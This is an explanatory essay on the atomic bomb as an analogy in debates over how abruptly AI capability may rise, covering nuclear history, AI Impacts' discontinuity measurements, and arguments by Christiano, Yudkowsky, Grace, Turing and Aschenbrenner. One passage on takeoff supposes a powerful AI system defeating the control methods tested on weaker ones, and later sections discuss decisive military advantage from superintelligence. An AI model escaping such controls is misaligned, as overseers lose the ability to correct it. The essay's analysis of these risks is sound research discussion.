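# Nuclear weapons as an analogy in arguments about sudden AI capability gains

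## What jumped in 1945, and how long did it take?

The atomic bomb is a common comparison in arguments about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve. In the thousand years or so after gunpowder was invented, the best explosives became roughly four times as strong, weight for weight. Then in 1945 the United States built bombs that were, by the same measure, a couple of thousand times stronger than the best of those explosives. People who expect AI to improve abruptly cite this jump as a precedent, while those who expect gradual improvement answer that explosives are a poor guide to software.

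### How an atomic bomb works

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron (an uncharged particle found in nuclei) strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two smaller ones and releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction can. It also releases two or three neutrons.

A single fission has no noticeable effect. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the gap between one fission and a useful explosion at more than 20 orders of magnitude, or a factor of over a hundred billion billion. A chain reaction closes that gap because the neutrons from one fission cause further fissions. If each fission sets off two others, the count doubles every generation, and about eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb,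 eighty generations take about a millionth of a second.

Fissile material can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. The main kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. It is hard because the two kinds of uranium are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them using a weight difference of about 1%. Ord estimates that this separation took about 60% of the American bomb project's budget. Plutonium avoids this problem because a nuclear reactor can make it from uranium-238, and chemists can then extract it by ordinary chemical means. The United States pursued both routes at once, and they produced bombs within weeks of each other.

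### From Berlin to New Mexico

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium among the products. Barium is little more than half as heavy as uranium, and nobody expected it there. Hahn sent the results to the physicist Lise Meitner, who worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the uranium nucleus had split. Atomic Archive, an online history of the bomb, dates the publication of the chemists' results to 6 January 1939 and of Meitner and Frisch's explanation to 11 February. By late April a French team had measured the neutrons that fission releases and reported in *Nature* that there were enough for a chain reaction.

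The American effort was small for some time after that. President Roosevelt supported it after the August 1939 letter from Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, but according to Ord it then languished for three years under a badly run committee with few resources. He puts spending at about $15 million in those years and about $1.8 billion in the next three. Even in December 1942, when physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, the bomb was still mostly theoretical.

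The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. A uranium bomb called Little Boy destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb called Fat Man destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August.

The work took about six years and seven months counting from Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, or about three years counting from the first serious funding. The difference matters because knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb. Ord points out that all five major powers of the war made some attempt at one. Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem, and the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff when it returned to the subject in 1943. Britain was ahead of the United States on theory for a while, but only the United States paid for the factories in time.

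The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1,889,604,000 through the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. Of that, 63% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the enrichment plants stood, and 21% to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, received 4%.

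Katja Grace's *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) gives the cost as "nominal $19Bn" (in the dollars of the time), which is ten times too high. She adds that the sum was roughly 1% of American GDP in 1943. GDP that year was about $200 billion, so the percentage fits $1.9 billion. The error looks like a slipped decimal point, and her reasoning still holds with the correct figure.

The size of the workforce also depends on what one counts. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to find that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. But workers left constantly (construction at Hanford lost about a fifth of its workforce every month), so the total number who worked on the project was far higher. Wellerstein estimates that it had reached about 485,000 by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. By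 the end of 1946, total hires were about 610,000. The 485,000 figure is less certain than the peak because he extrapolated it from an average turnover rate, but it is a better measure of how many people it took to make the bombs.

### Seven thousand years in one step

The usual estimate of the jump's size, expressed in years, comes from AI Impacts, the research group where Grace did her work on the bomb. The group studies the future of AI partly through the history of other technologies. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, then subtracts the time that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

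AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years' progress a substantial discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years' a large one. A technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress overnight scores zero, because catching up after a lull does not count. Researchers judge separately, by eye, whether a jump departs from a clear trend or a noisy one.

For explosives, the metric is the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of mass of the explosive, so TNT scores 1. Gunpowder, which enters the data around the year 800, scores about 0.5. The strongest chemical explosive before the bomb was hexanitrobenzene, at 1.85 in 1942. Fat Man, which weighed 4.6 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT, scores about 4,500.

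The calculation treats progress as exponential, meaning growth by a constant percentage each year. From 0.5 to 1.85 is a factor of 3.7, spread over 1,142 years. That is growth of about 0.115% a year, or one doubling every 605 years. From 1.85 to 4,500 is a factor of about 2,430, or eleven and a quarter doublings. At 605 years each, those doublings would have taken about 6,805 years. Subtract the three years between 1942 and 1945, and the result is about 6,800. In one line:

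ln(4,500 / 1.85) ÷ [ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142] − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds this to about seven thousand years. The inputs are mostly correct. The page calls Fat Man the first nuclear weapon, although two nuclear explosions preceded it, but the error hardly matters. Little Boy weighed 4.4 tonnes and had a yield of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 3,400 times its weight, and putting that ratio into the formula still gives about 6,600 years.

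The metric also somewhat understates the jump, because the figure for Fat Man includes the casing and all the machinery, while the figures for chemical explosives cover the explosive alone. A whole chemical bomb scores lower than the explosive inside it. Grand Slam, a British bomb of nearly ten tonnes, scores 0.66.

Years of progress are a weak unit for measuring this jump, because a trend that doubles every six centuries turns any sizeable improvement into an enormous number of years. The trend also rests on very few data points, and only the first and last set its rate. AI Impacts still got more than three thousand years when it left out gunpowder, and a straight-line trend would give about 3.8 million years. The choice among these figures matters little, since all of them are far past the hundred-year mark. The more reliable fact is that the new explosive was over two thousand times as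 strong as the old one, with nothing in between.

Explosive power per unit weight kept rising after 1945. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) notes that by 1960 the best nuclear weapons were about 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight, a further factor of about 1,100 in fifteen years. This increase gets less attention than the one in 1945, perhaps because it came in several steps, but it was nearly as large in proportion.

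Explosive energy per dollar, however, did not clearly jump. AI Impacts estimates that building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent (in 2014 dollars, excluding development costs), compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. The evidence is thin, because the TNT figure is an old price for the bare explosive, but nothing in it suggests that the first atomic bombs provided explosive energy more cheaply than TNT.

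Whether anything jumped in 1945 depends on the metric. An air force cares about weight, because aircraft have to carry the bombs, while a treasury cares about price. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests without figures that the cost of delivering an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive, since one aircraft could now do the work of many, and aircraft and crews appear to cost much more than the bombs they carry. If she is right, the answer also depends on which cost is measured.

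### What a sudden gain in AI would mean

The AI counterpart to this is called takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more.

Speed and discontinuity are easy to confuse. A takeoff could be fast without a discontinuity if AI had been accelerating for years and the curve became very steep. Or a new method might advance AI as much in one afternoon as earlier methods had in decades, then yield nothing more for years. The choice of metric is as much of a problem here as it is with explosives. A model's test score could jump while its effect on the economy grows slowly, because companies need time to reorganise around it.

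The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Whether takeoff is fast depends on how long each round takes. If the first new generation of AI takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits within two years. If the easy improvements are found first and each generation takes a tenth longer than the last, ten generations take about sixteen years. The pace depends on whether better researchers speed up the work more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down, and nobody can settle that from the definition of recursive self-improvement.

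A sudden gain would matter mostly because people learn to handle a technology by working with it. Developers test a model, find its faults, and fix them in the next one, which works tolerably well as long as the next model resembles the last. A sudden gain removes the models in between. A method for keeping AI under control might work on every system weak enough to be harmless, then get its first real test on a system strong enough to defeat it.

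Governments have the same difficulty on a longer timescale. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can do something about a takeoff that lasts ten, and nothing about one that lasts a month. (Gradual progress would not guarantee that anyone acted in time. It would only leave them the chance.)

A six-month lead matters little when AI progress is slow, but in a takeoff that lasts weeks, rivals might not have time to respond before the leading company or country has systems they can't match.

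## What do writers on AI use the bomb to argue?

Writers on AI use the atomic bomb to make at least five arguments. Each depends on a different assumption about AI, so refuting one may not refute the others.

| Argument | Premise from nuclear history | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Explosives became thousands of times stronger in one step | AI is a technology too, and nothing exempts it | AI could jump |
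| Frequency | A fair share of technologies have made jumps of that kind | AI resembles those technologies | A jump in AI is fairly likely |
| Threshold | A nuclear pile does almost nothing below a critical size and runs away above it | AI that improves AI feeds itself in the same way | Progress will speed up sharply once AI passes some level |
| Expert error | Leading physicists played down the bomb a few years before it existed | Doubts about sudden AI progress are no better founded | Those doubts are weak evidence |
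| First mover | The first country with the bomb had a weapon no rival could match | Advanced AI turns into power just as directly, and rivals can't catch up in time | Whoever builds it first gains a decisive lead |

Few writers set out their reasoning like this. Most mention the bomb in passing, and the reader has to work out which argument they mean.

### Fission weapons as an example

*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that AI will progress gradually. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a good deal. He could be wrong if AI depends on some "secret sauce", a single insight that takes it from nearly useless to very powerful. Christiano thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology, and he asked people who disagreed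 for their best historical examples.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since at least 2008 that AI will improve very abruptly, responded to the essay in September 2021 with a list in which the bomb appears only as "fission weapons?" The list also includes the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), and two systems from the company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

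The bomb is a good counterexample to the claim that powerful technologies always have weaker versions first, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. Yudkowsky used it that way later in his comments, when he remarked that nobody had built a "preatomic bomb". This is the possibility argument, which requires almost no assumptions about AI and therefore proves little about it.

Christiano had not claimed that technologies always improve gradually. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. To raise that estimate much, Yudkowsky would have to show that sudden jumps are common, and his examples can't show this because he chose them for having jumped. Christiano answered with chess programs, ships and computers, which improved gradually.

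Alexander calls this exchange of favourite comparisons "reference class tennis". In his parody, AI will be slow because it is an invention like the computer, fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb, slow because it will sit inside a hard case like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. The remedy is to count jumps across many technologies that were not chosen because they had jumped. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already gone through most of the same examples and concluded that they contradicted one another too much to settle anything.

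### Turing's atomic pile

The threshold argument has a different origin. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answers an objection he took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine responds to an idea someone puts into it and then falls quiet, like a piano string after the hammer has struck it.

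Turing compared minds to atomic piles, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance can keep growing until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical, so a single idea might grow into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

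Turing's question was about originality. The supercritical machine he imagined has ideas of its own, but it does not build better machines, and he did not claim that AI would arrive suddenly. Later in the paper he estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write the program he had in mind, though he hoped for a quicker method. He described his comparisons of the mind to an atomic pile and to the skins of an onion as "recitations tending to produce belief", not as convincing arguments.

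His human examples also show a gap in the comparison, which is that being above the threshold doesn't determine how far the growth goes. If some people already have supercritical minds, their ideas multiply for a while and then stop, because people get tired, run out of evidence or die.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky compared this process, called recursive self-improvement, to a nuclear chain reaction in his comments on Christiano. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear pile behaves very differently at a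 multiplication factor (the average number of further fissions each fission causes) of 0.999 than at 1.001. The mediocre stage might come first, he argued, but last only a month or an hour.

For the chain-reaction analogy to hold, each improvement in AI has to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of the same size. The cycle also has to run quickly compared with the human work that started it. The argument doesn't depend on the bomb having been a surprise or on how strong earlier explosives were. It works equally well with a reactor, which is the example Turing used.

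### Two kinds of abruptness

In January 2015, Grace wrote a correction because readers easily confuse Yudkowsky's threshold argument with the thousandfold jump in the power of explosives in 1945. She explained that his analogy concerns what happens inside a single nuclear pile and has nothing to do with that jump. People add fissile material with little effect until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction proceeds much faster than the human actions that assembled it. Similarly, people might add intelligence to an AI with little effect until it starts a chain of improvements that proceeds faster than their own work.

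Her main reason is that older explosives also relied on chain reactions, in a loose sense, yet the technology improved slowly. In gunpowder, heat rather than neutrons sets off the next grain. A barrel of it explodes in a fraction of a second, but chemical explosives took about six centuries to double in strength.

In 1945, weapon designers went from using chemical reactions as a source of energy to using nuclear ones, and no source in between existed. Grace saw no obvious gap like this in AI.

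She argued that the critical mass threshold can explain only a tiny part of the historical jump, even though it may have ruled out the weak nuclear bombs that would otherwise have filled the gap between TNT and Hiroshima. Nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first explosion. Even if there had been no threshold and nuclear bombs had grown stronger smoothly throughout those years, the world would still have made about seven thousand years' progress in seven years, or a thousand years' worth every year.

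Seven weeks later, Grace gave critical mass a larger role. She pointed out that a powerful new principle need not produce a powerful first product. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars did so by only a little, and jet cars then kept improving. Nuclear bombs might also have started out barely stronger than TNT, but she thought critical mass prevented this, because a bomb that has too little fissile material or contains it badly never starts a chain reaction.

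A reader objected in the comments that weak nuclear bombs are possible. A poorly made one can "fizzle", blowing itself apart before it releases much energy, and the United States later built a weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. A second commenter replied that Grace had meant explosive power per unit of weight, and the Davy Crockett looks far less weak by that measure.

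Arithmetic supports the second commenter. A bomb of Fat Man's weight that fizzled with a yield of only 500 tonnes of TNT would still have released about a hundred times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. So weak nuclear bombs were possible, but the nucleus holds so much energy that even a weak one would probably have been a large jump. AI Impacts reached a similar view in its later case study, attributing the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies and finding no direct link to the chain reaction.

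Grace's January post ends by advising people who remember only that AI is like nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons were abrupt, to try not to infer that AI is especially likely to be abrupt. The inference confuses two features of nuclear weapons. AI is likened to them because their reaction feeds itself, but they are called abrupt because of their place in the history of explosives. She leaves open that AI might resemble a nuclear pile in some important way.

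If improvements in AI set off a chain reaction of further improvements, one project's runaway progress could also be a jump in the state of the technology. These two kinds of abruptness were separate in explosives, because the chain reaction in a bomb releases energy but does nothing to design a better bomb. Evidence that they could coincide in AI has to come from how AI research works, and the strength of Fat Man has no bearing on it.

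### What Soares and Grace meant by a discontinuity

A similar confusion came up in 2018 between Grace and Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares found that people who used the word "discontinuity" for his position had usually misunderstood it. He expected AI systems that rewrite themselves to improve in leaps, but he thought the central disagreement was about something else.

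Soares said that different teams will build AI in different ways, and that each design will improve along its own curve. Some of those curves will be very steep at the start. Google's search engine, for example, improved extremely fast between not working and working a little. AlphaZero made no great leaps as it learned, but its designers had rebuilt AlphaGo rather than just training it further, and the new version learned along a much steeper curve. Soares thought a new system might sometimes overtake all of human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after coming online. The main question for him was whether most progress would come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems on steeper ones.

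Grace replied that she usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the one before it. A leap during the training of a single system might leave it no further ahead of its predecessor than usual, and in that case she didn't see why the leap would matter. If the leap did put the new system far ahead, she thought people should talk about that difference directly.

Grace and Soares disagree less than it first appears. Suppose a program learns chess from nothing in a day, along a smooth curve, and finishes slightly better than the best existing program. It learned fast, but there is no discontinuity in Grace's sense. If it finishes twenty years of ordinary progress ahead, there is a large discontinuity, even though the learning curve was smooth. Grace would therefore count Soares's steep new systems as discontinuities whenever they landed far above the old ones. The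 measurements of explosives also use Grace's sense, and ignore what happens during a single blast.

Their remaining disagreement is a factual one about how much more capable the new designs will be than the old systems. Nuclear weapons went through the same kind of design change after 1945.

### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) opens its case for a fast takeoff from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at roughly human level, to superintelligence, or AI far beyond that level, by comparing it to the move from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. He writes that the atomic bomb did with one device what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, and that seven years later the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, multiplied yields a thousandfold again. He calls the atomic bomb "a more efficient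 bombing campaign" and the hydrogen bomb "a country-annihilating device", and adds, "So it will be with AGI and Superintelligence."

His dates are right, but his thousandfold figure is rounded up. Fabry (2015) dates the first hydrogen bomb test, code-named Mike, to 1 November 1952, a little over seven years after Hiroshima. Mike exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 690 times the yield of Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, and 520 times that of Fat Man. The United States reached a thousand times Little Boy's yield with Castle Bravo, eight and a half years after Hiroshima. Carr (2015), in *Thermonuclear Explosions*, dates that test to 1 March 1954 and puts its yield at 15 million tons.

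Fusion also accounts for only part of the gain. *Operation Ivy 1952*, an online history of the test series that included Mike, describes a second test called King, the largest pure fission bomb ever exploded. King yielded 500,000 tons, about 33 times as much as Little Boy had seven years earlier. Fusion added a further factor of 21. At the rate fission bombs had been improving, that increase would have taken about six years, which is less than the ten years of progress AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

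This calculation is rough, since it rests on two bombs. In Aschenbrenner's favour, nobody tested a pure fission bomb larger than King, so fission bombs may have been near their practical limit, and larger yields may have required the hydrogen bomb.

The gain was smaller still relative to weight. Mike was an 82-ton refrigerated apparatus that no aircraft of the time could have carried. Its yield was equivalent to about 127,000 times its weight in TNT, compared with about 3,400 times for Little Boy, a roughly 37-fold improvement. The step from chemical explosives to the first atomic bombs was around fifty times larger on the same measure.

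The comparison does support one of Aschenbrenner's claims, that a technology can keep advancing after it reaches a landmark and that the next advance can matter as much as the landmark itself. This is a reason not to assume that AI will level off at human ability.

The analogy with the bomb doesn't support Aschenbrenner's claim about speed. He expects it to take about a year, or at most a few, to get from fully automated AI researchers to superintelligence. Getting from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb took seven years, which would count as a slow takeoff. Also, although atomic bombs ignited hydrogen bombs, people designed the hydrogen bombs, and atomic bombs did nothing to speed up that research.

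He argues that progress could be fast because something like 100 million automated researchers could fit a decade's improvement in AI methods into a year. He accepts that limited computing power for experiments would slow them down, and he thinks an overnight intelligence explosion is implausible. His argument for speed may be right, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with the hydrogen bomb.

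Aschenbrenner makes better use of the comparison in a footnote to the same essay. He blames much of the Cold War's perversity on governments that replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without rethinking their policies and war plans. Rules written for human-level AI could become outdated in the same way.

### Doubtful experts and second place

Aschenbrenner ends the essay with the expert-error argument. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not convince anyone. After the discovery of fission he pressed for secrecy, while Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr and most of their colleagues thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction. Einstein had not considered one, but he saw its implications as soon as Szilard explained it.

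The story removes one reason to dismiss sudden gains in AI but gives no reason to expect them. Experts have also dismissed many ideas that came to nothing, and few people retell those stories. The parallel holds only if today's doubters are reacting mainly to how strange the idea sounds, but some of them have specific objections. For example, others can check the claim that scarce compute will hold back automated scientists, and a physicist's mistake in 1939 doesn't refute it. Aschenbrenner also reports that many senior scientists at AI laboratories find a rapid intelligence explosion plausible, which makes it harder to argue that the field is overlooking the possibility.

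The first-mover argument is about the military advantage that would follow a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", and he compares a country without it to a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats as a real possibility a "wonder weapon", an AI that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It also lists reasons why the nuclear comparison might mislead.

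AI's effects might take longer to appear than the bomb's did. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and political change followed quickly. AI might spread more like electricity, which took decades to transform economies, and the countries that adopt it best might gain the advantage instead of the one that invents it.

Another argument is that a rival's progress in AI is hard to see. After the first Soviet nuclear test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute expects there to be no comparable way to detect superintelligence, so a country might not know whether it was ahead or behind.

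Being first in AI therefore gives a decisive lead only if the leader recognises what it has and turns it into power before rivals build, copy or steal the same thing. A sudden gain would not give one company a decisive lead if a second made the same gain a month later and both needed a year to put it to use. A gradual gain could still be decisive if the leader stayed far enough ahead for long enough.

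## Does one jump in explosives make a jump in AI more likely?

One jump barely changes an estimate of how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) measured 38 technological trends and found that 12 contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. One of the 12 is the power of explosives by weight, which jumped by about seven thousand years' progress. Removing it lowers the share from 12 in 38 (32%) to 11 in 37 (30%).

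### Counting jumps

The other trends are not a random sample. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. It then chose areas to investigate and looked for metrics with usable data. The researchers wanted to find large jumps and learn when they happen, so they expected their cases to be "heavily skewed" towards such jumps.

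The researchers ended up with 21 areas, including bridges, ships, cotton gins, particle accelerators and chess programs. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years' progress and 15 had one of at least a hundred. After they set aside jumps from unclear trends, 12 trends remained, and ten events accounted for all their large jumps.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile, and a material that conducted electricity without resistance at a record temperature. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

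AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because of how the researchers chose their cases. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and read up on each. He judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

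Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, leaving 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated seven of the technologies he had marked as big jumps and had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of his twelve would pass, or 10% of the 50. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and Sempere warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. Still, his method was quite different from AI Impacts', and its results suggest that the true share is well below 32%.

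These are the chances of a jump at *some* point in a technology's history, but the debate about takeoff is mostly about a jump when AI reaches roughly human ability. Sempere's figures imply a chance of about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random, or around 1% a decade. When Sempere brought his 24% into the debate, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the number was reasonable for a whole history but that he would go much lower for the specific jump in dispute, partly because so many people had already spent decades looking for easy gains in AI.

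Sempere gave a higher estimate for AI, with about a 30% chance of a jump over its whole development and a 2% chance each year if it was going to jump at all. One reason was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. He admitted that he had no principled way to make this adjustment. Others replied that GPT-3 had continued a trend OpenAI already knew from smaller models.

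AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers eleven reasons why AI might be more prone to jumps than other technologies, and finds none of them convincing. One is that whoever builds a single advanced AI can immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

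The group calls the question open and the base rate (how often jumps happen among comparable technologies) "extremely low". It first published that judgement in February 2018, when it had verified only about five jumps. It kept the wording in a May 2020 update, a month after Grace reported that jumps were more common than she had thought. "Extremely low" fits a rate of 0.1% a year, but it is a strange way to describe something that may happen to one technology in ten.

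### Famous jumps and convenient metrics

People trying to think of sudden technologies will probably think of the atomic bomb early on. Decades of small improvements in batteries are harder to recall, so a list of technologies made from memory will contain too many jumps.

Fame is also a poor guide to which technologies jumped ahead of their trends. Grace and her colleagues expected to see penicillin's effect in the figures for syphilis, but American deaths from the disease fell without a jump, and fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which schoolbooks treat as revolutionary, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. Two obscure earlier gins look like much larger jumps, though the records may be incomplete. The Paris Gun, which few people remember, sent shells about 42 kilometres up and put the altitude record 227 years ahead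 of its trend.

Relying on memory can also make jumps seem rarer than they are. Grace at first took the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that jumps were rare, but she changed her mind after her team kept finding them in places where it wasn't particularly looking.

The size of a jump also depends on how it is measured. The Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if that acceleration had continued, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

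The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 counts as a jump of 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship took over a week, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Aircraft show how gradual progress on one measure can cause a jump on another. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. Crossing the Atlantic at that speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners, but it couldn't fly nearly that far. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the ocean, and when one had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ship.

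The atomic bomb was a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not clearly in price per unit of energy. The case for a jump in the cost of killing people is somewhere in between. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs were about as cost-effective as firebombing, even counting the full cost of the Manhattan Project, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950.

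There may be a general reason why value for money jumps less than performance. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, with no jump in value for money. The survey's results loosely fit this explanation. Trends in particular features of a product, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while all the other trends had 0.7. If AI follows the same pattern, a sudden rise in a test score is more likely than a sudden rise in what AI is worth to paying users. The argument fails if nobody sees the gain coming, because nobody would spend money to reach it early.

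A commenter on Sempere's survey complained that anyone with enough hindsight and enough variables can find a metric that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases, for instance, followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic still felt sudden. The commenter preferred to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European shipbuilders saw their ships improve gradually, but the change may have been sudden for the Aztecs. This is a good test for anyone worried that AI will surprise governments, although the answer depends on how closely people were watching as well as how fast the technology moved.

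### A superbomb foretold in 1800

In September 2021, several colleagues joined Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff, and some of them discussed whether the history of technology was any use at all. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, objected to the idea that new technologies always start out weak. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics will one day allow bombs that can level cities, and asked how likely it is that the first such bomb will also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way.

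Someone who relied on past inventions would call such a jump in explosive power very unlikely, since no earlier invention had made a similar one. Bensinger thought such confidence was a mistake. The bomb's power depends on physics, and we can learn almost nothing about it from the first steam engines and telescopes.

Shah would still start from past inventions. If one technology in twenty had made a jump of the relevant kind, he said, a person in 1800 should put the chance of such a jump at about 5% and revise that estimate as they learn more. "Totally new physics" is an important detail that should change the estimate. Shah also started at roughly 5% for AI, but he saw no detail that should change his estimate much. Nobody expects anything strange to happen when ordinary bombs first become big enough to demolish a football stadium, and he didn't see why human-level intelligence should be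 a more special point than that.

He compared this to a claim that Alice, a randomly chosen American, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The chance is under 10%. It goes up a little if she loves Halloween and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year. Someone who knows nothing else about Alice can't point to a fact about her that rules the skeleton out, but should still think the claim is probably false.

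Bensinger replied that some facts make the base rate irrelevant. Most shops don't sell books, but that doesn't matter to a customer standing in a bookshop. He thought building AI with humanlike general intelligence was closer to "inventing a new human" than to inventing another machine, and humans had already taken over the world once. Shah didn't see why a human brain was different in kind from existing neural networks.

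Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, raised a different difficulty. If ignorance of the relevant physics is enough to put the chance of a dramatic jump in AI above 5%, the same reasoning seems to give every start-up that promises to transform its industry more than a 5% chance of succeeding. Many of those promises also sound plausible and depend on facts about the physical world. Karnofsky noted that the investor Peter Thiel had backed many such companies and that, as far as he knew, none had come close to its original vision. Bensinger's approach needs some way to distinguish AI from these cases, and Karnofsky thought the only one he could offer was "general intelligence is different".

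Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed with Bensinger that facts about AI should count for more than historical examples, but he thought Bensinger underrated the examples. He listed three ways in which they can inform a forecast:

- Different fields may have deep similarities. Ngo found Bensinger's case against this fairly compelling, though he noted that the laws of statistics, for one, apply almost everywhere.
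- History shows how people make discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, and there is a way to build advanced AI without one, then people will more likely get there that way.
- History shows how forecasters go wrong. If people usually exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies, they may be doing the same with AI.

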